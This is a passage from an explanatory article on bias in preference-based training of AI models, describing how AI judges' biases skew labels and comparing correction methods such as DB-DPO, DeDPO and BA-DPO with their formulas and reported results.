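It's debatable how much of the implicit score reflects racial prejudice. Dark colours have negative associations that may have little to do with race, and the researchers count any match that could plausibly be read as racial. The result for names suggests that the aligned model might treat people much better than its score of 91.4% implies. Still, a developer who had run only the explicit test would have missed the problem.

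### Bias in the preference labels

The labels used in training can also introduce bias. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have another AI model judge the pairs of answers. These judges tend to favour longer answers, the answer shown first and text like their own. Adding more labels from the same judge doesn't help, because it has the same biases each time.

Two methods from 2026, Xia and colleagues' DB-DPO and Pham and colleagues' DeDPO, use a small set of reliable labels to correct a much larger set from an AI judge. Both also have the judge label the reliable set, which shows how its errors change the loss, and then subtract that effect from the loss on the larger set. In DB-DPO, if $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, $\hat z$ the judge's label and $z$ the reliable one, the corrected loss is

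$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reliable}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big]$$

There are $N$ pairs in the large set and $n$ in the small one. The weight $w$ corrects for differences between the two sources of pairs. DeDPO doesn't need it because it assumes the human-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same pool.

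DeDPO is easiest to follow with four similar pairs, each showing a cartoonish picture and a realistic one. Suppose the judge prefers the cartoonish picture every time, which we write as a label of 1. A person checks one pair and prefers the realistic picture, a label of 0. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to leaving the unchecked labels alone and changing the checked one to

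$$\hat z + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat z) = 1 + 4\,(0 - 1) = -3$$

where $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of checked and unchecked pairs. The four labels are now 1, 1, 1 and −3. They average 0, as they would if a person had labelled every pair.

This correction is right on average, whatever the quality of the judge, but it can be unstable. With a label of −3, the loss on the checked pair has no lower limit, and it keeps pushing the model towards the realistic picture however strongly the model already prefers it. The three wrong labels counteract this push only if the model treats all four pairs alike. Pham and colleagues used equal numbers of checked and unchecked pairs in each batch, which reduced the multiplier from 4 to 2, and trained for at most 1,000 steps.

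In those experiments, DeDPO trained SDXL on 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from an AI judge. The model scored 22.83 on PickScore, a measure of how much people like a picture, compared with 22.61 when ordinary DPO used the same mixture of labels and 22.84 when people had labelled all 5,000 pairs. Human raters preferred DeDPO's pictures to those from ordinary DPO with the mixed labels in 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. The method helped less on a second dataset, where the judge already agreed with people 93% of the time. It also helped less when the image model labelled its own training data, because a judge that has already learned from the human labels makes few visible errors on them.

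Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on text, using judges they had deliberately biased. A fifth of the labels were reliable. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against a fixed alternative.

| Task | Judge favours | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | the first answer | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries | longer answers | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
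| Dialogue | text the judge itself would be likely to write | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

DB-DPO closed 55% of the gap for film reviews, but only about 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. AI models supplied even the "reliable" labels in these tests, so the results show that the method can move a model from one judge's preferences towards another's. The weights made little difference. On summaries, setting the estimated weights to 1 lowered the win rate by only 0.6 points.

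Neither team tested its method on social bias. Both methods could in principle correct a judge that favours one gender, but the reliable set would need enough pairs in which gender matters, and a random sample of 1,250 pairs might contain very few. These methods also treat the reliable labels as correct, so if the people who supply them share a prejudice, the corrected model will learn it.

Ferrara and colleagues' BA-DPO, which estimates annotators' leanings towards a named attribute, can correct a prejudice that the annotators share. It needs no trusted labels, but a program has to be able to detect the attribute in each answer. Let $u$ be the expression inside σ in the ordinary DPO loss. For annotator $k$, the loss on a pair becomes

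$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

where $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ are 1 if the winning or losing answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's leaning towards it. Suppose $\theta_k$ is 1 and training has just begun, so $u$ is zero. In ordinary DPO, every pair would have a weight of 0.5. In BA-DPO, a pair has a weight of 0.27 if the answer with the favoured attribute won and 0.73 if it lost. A vote that the annotator's leaning would predict therefore has less influence on the model.

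In the experiment with signed answers, Ferrara and colleagues estimated individual annotators' leanings accurately (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values). But a single parameter for the whole group produced almost the same model, so developers don't need to know who cast each vote. Methods designed to handle disagreement between annotators did much worse. One of them, Group-DRO, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift in names, because it can't correct a leaning that nearly everyone shares.

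The results with real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers, were more modest. BA-DPO removed about half the length that DPO had added. Ferrara and colleagues also checked whether the model's implicit reward predicted votes better when the two answers differed in length, as it would if the model had learned to favour length itself. For the smaller model, this advantage was 13 percentage points after DPO and at most 2 after BA-DPO.

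### When reducing one bias increases another

The clearest example of such a trade-off in preference training is that Markdown formatting increased under R-DPO's length penalty. After adjusting for length, the share of answers with Markdown was 58% for the reference model, 62% for ordinary DPO and 70% for R-DPO at its published strength. The annotators liked both long answers and formatted ones, and R-DPO penalised only length, so the model could still satisfy their preferences by adding formatting.

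The same thing could happen with social attributes. If annotators favour both a gender and an accent, penalising only the gender preference might strengthen the accent preference, though no study described here has tested this. The nearest evidence comes from the signed answers, where names signalled both gender and race. When Ferrara and colleagues gave BA-DPO information about only one of these attributes, the bias in the other remained, and the method removed only part of the bias it was meant to correct.

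Llama 3's lower explicit bias and higher implicit bias might be another such trade-off, though DPO may not be the cause. Developers should measure attributes they didn't try to correct, and compare the results with both the reference model and ordinary DPO. In the Markdown example, ordinary DPO had already increased formatting slightly, so comparing only with ordinary DPO would have understated the change.
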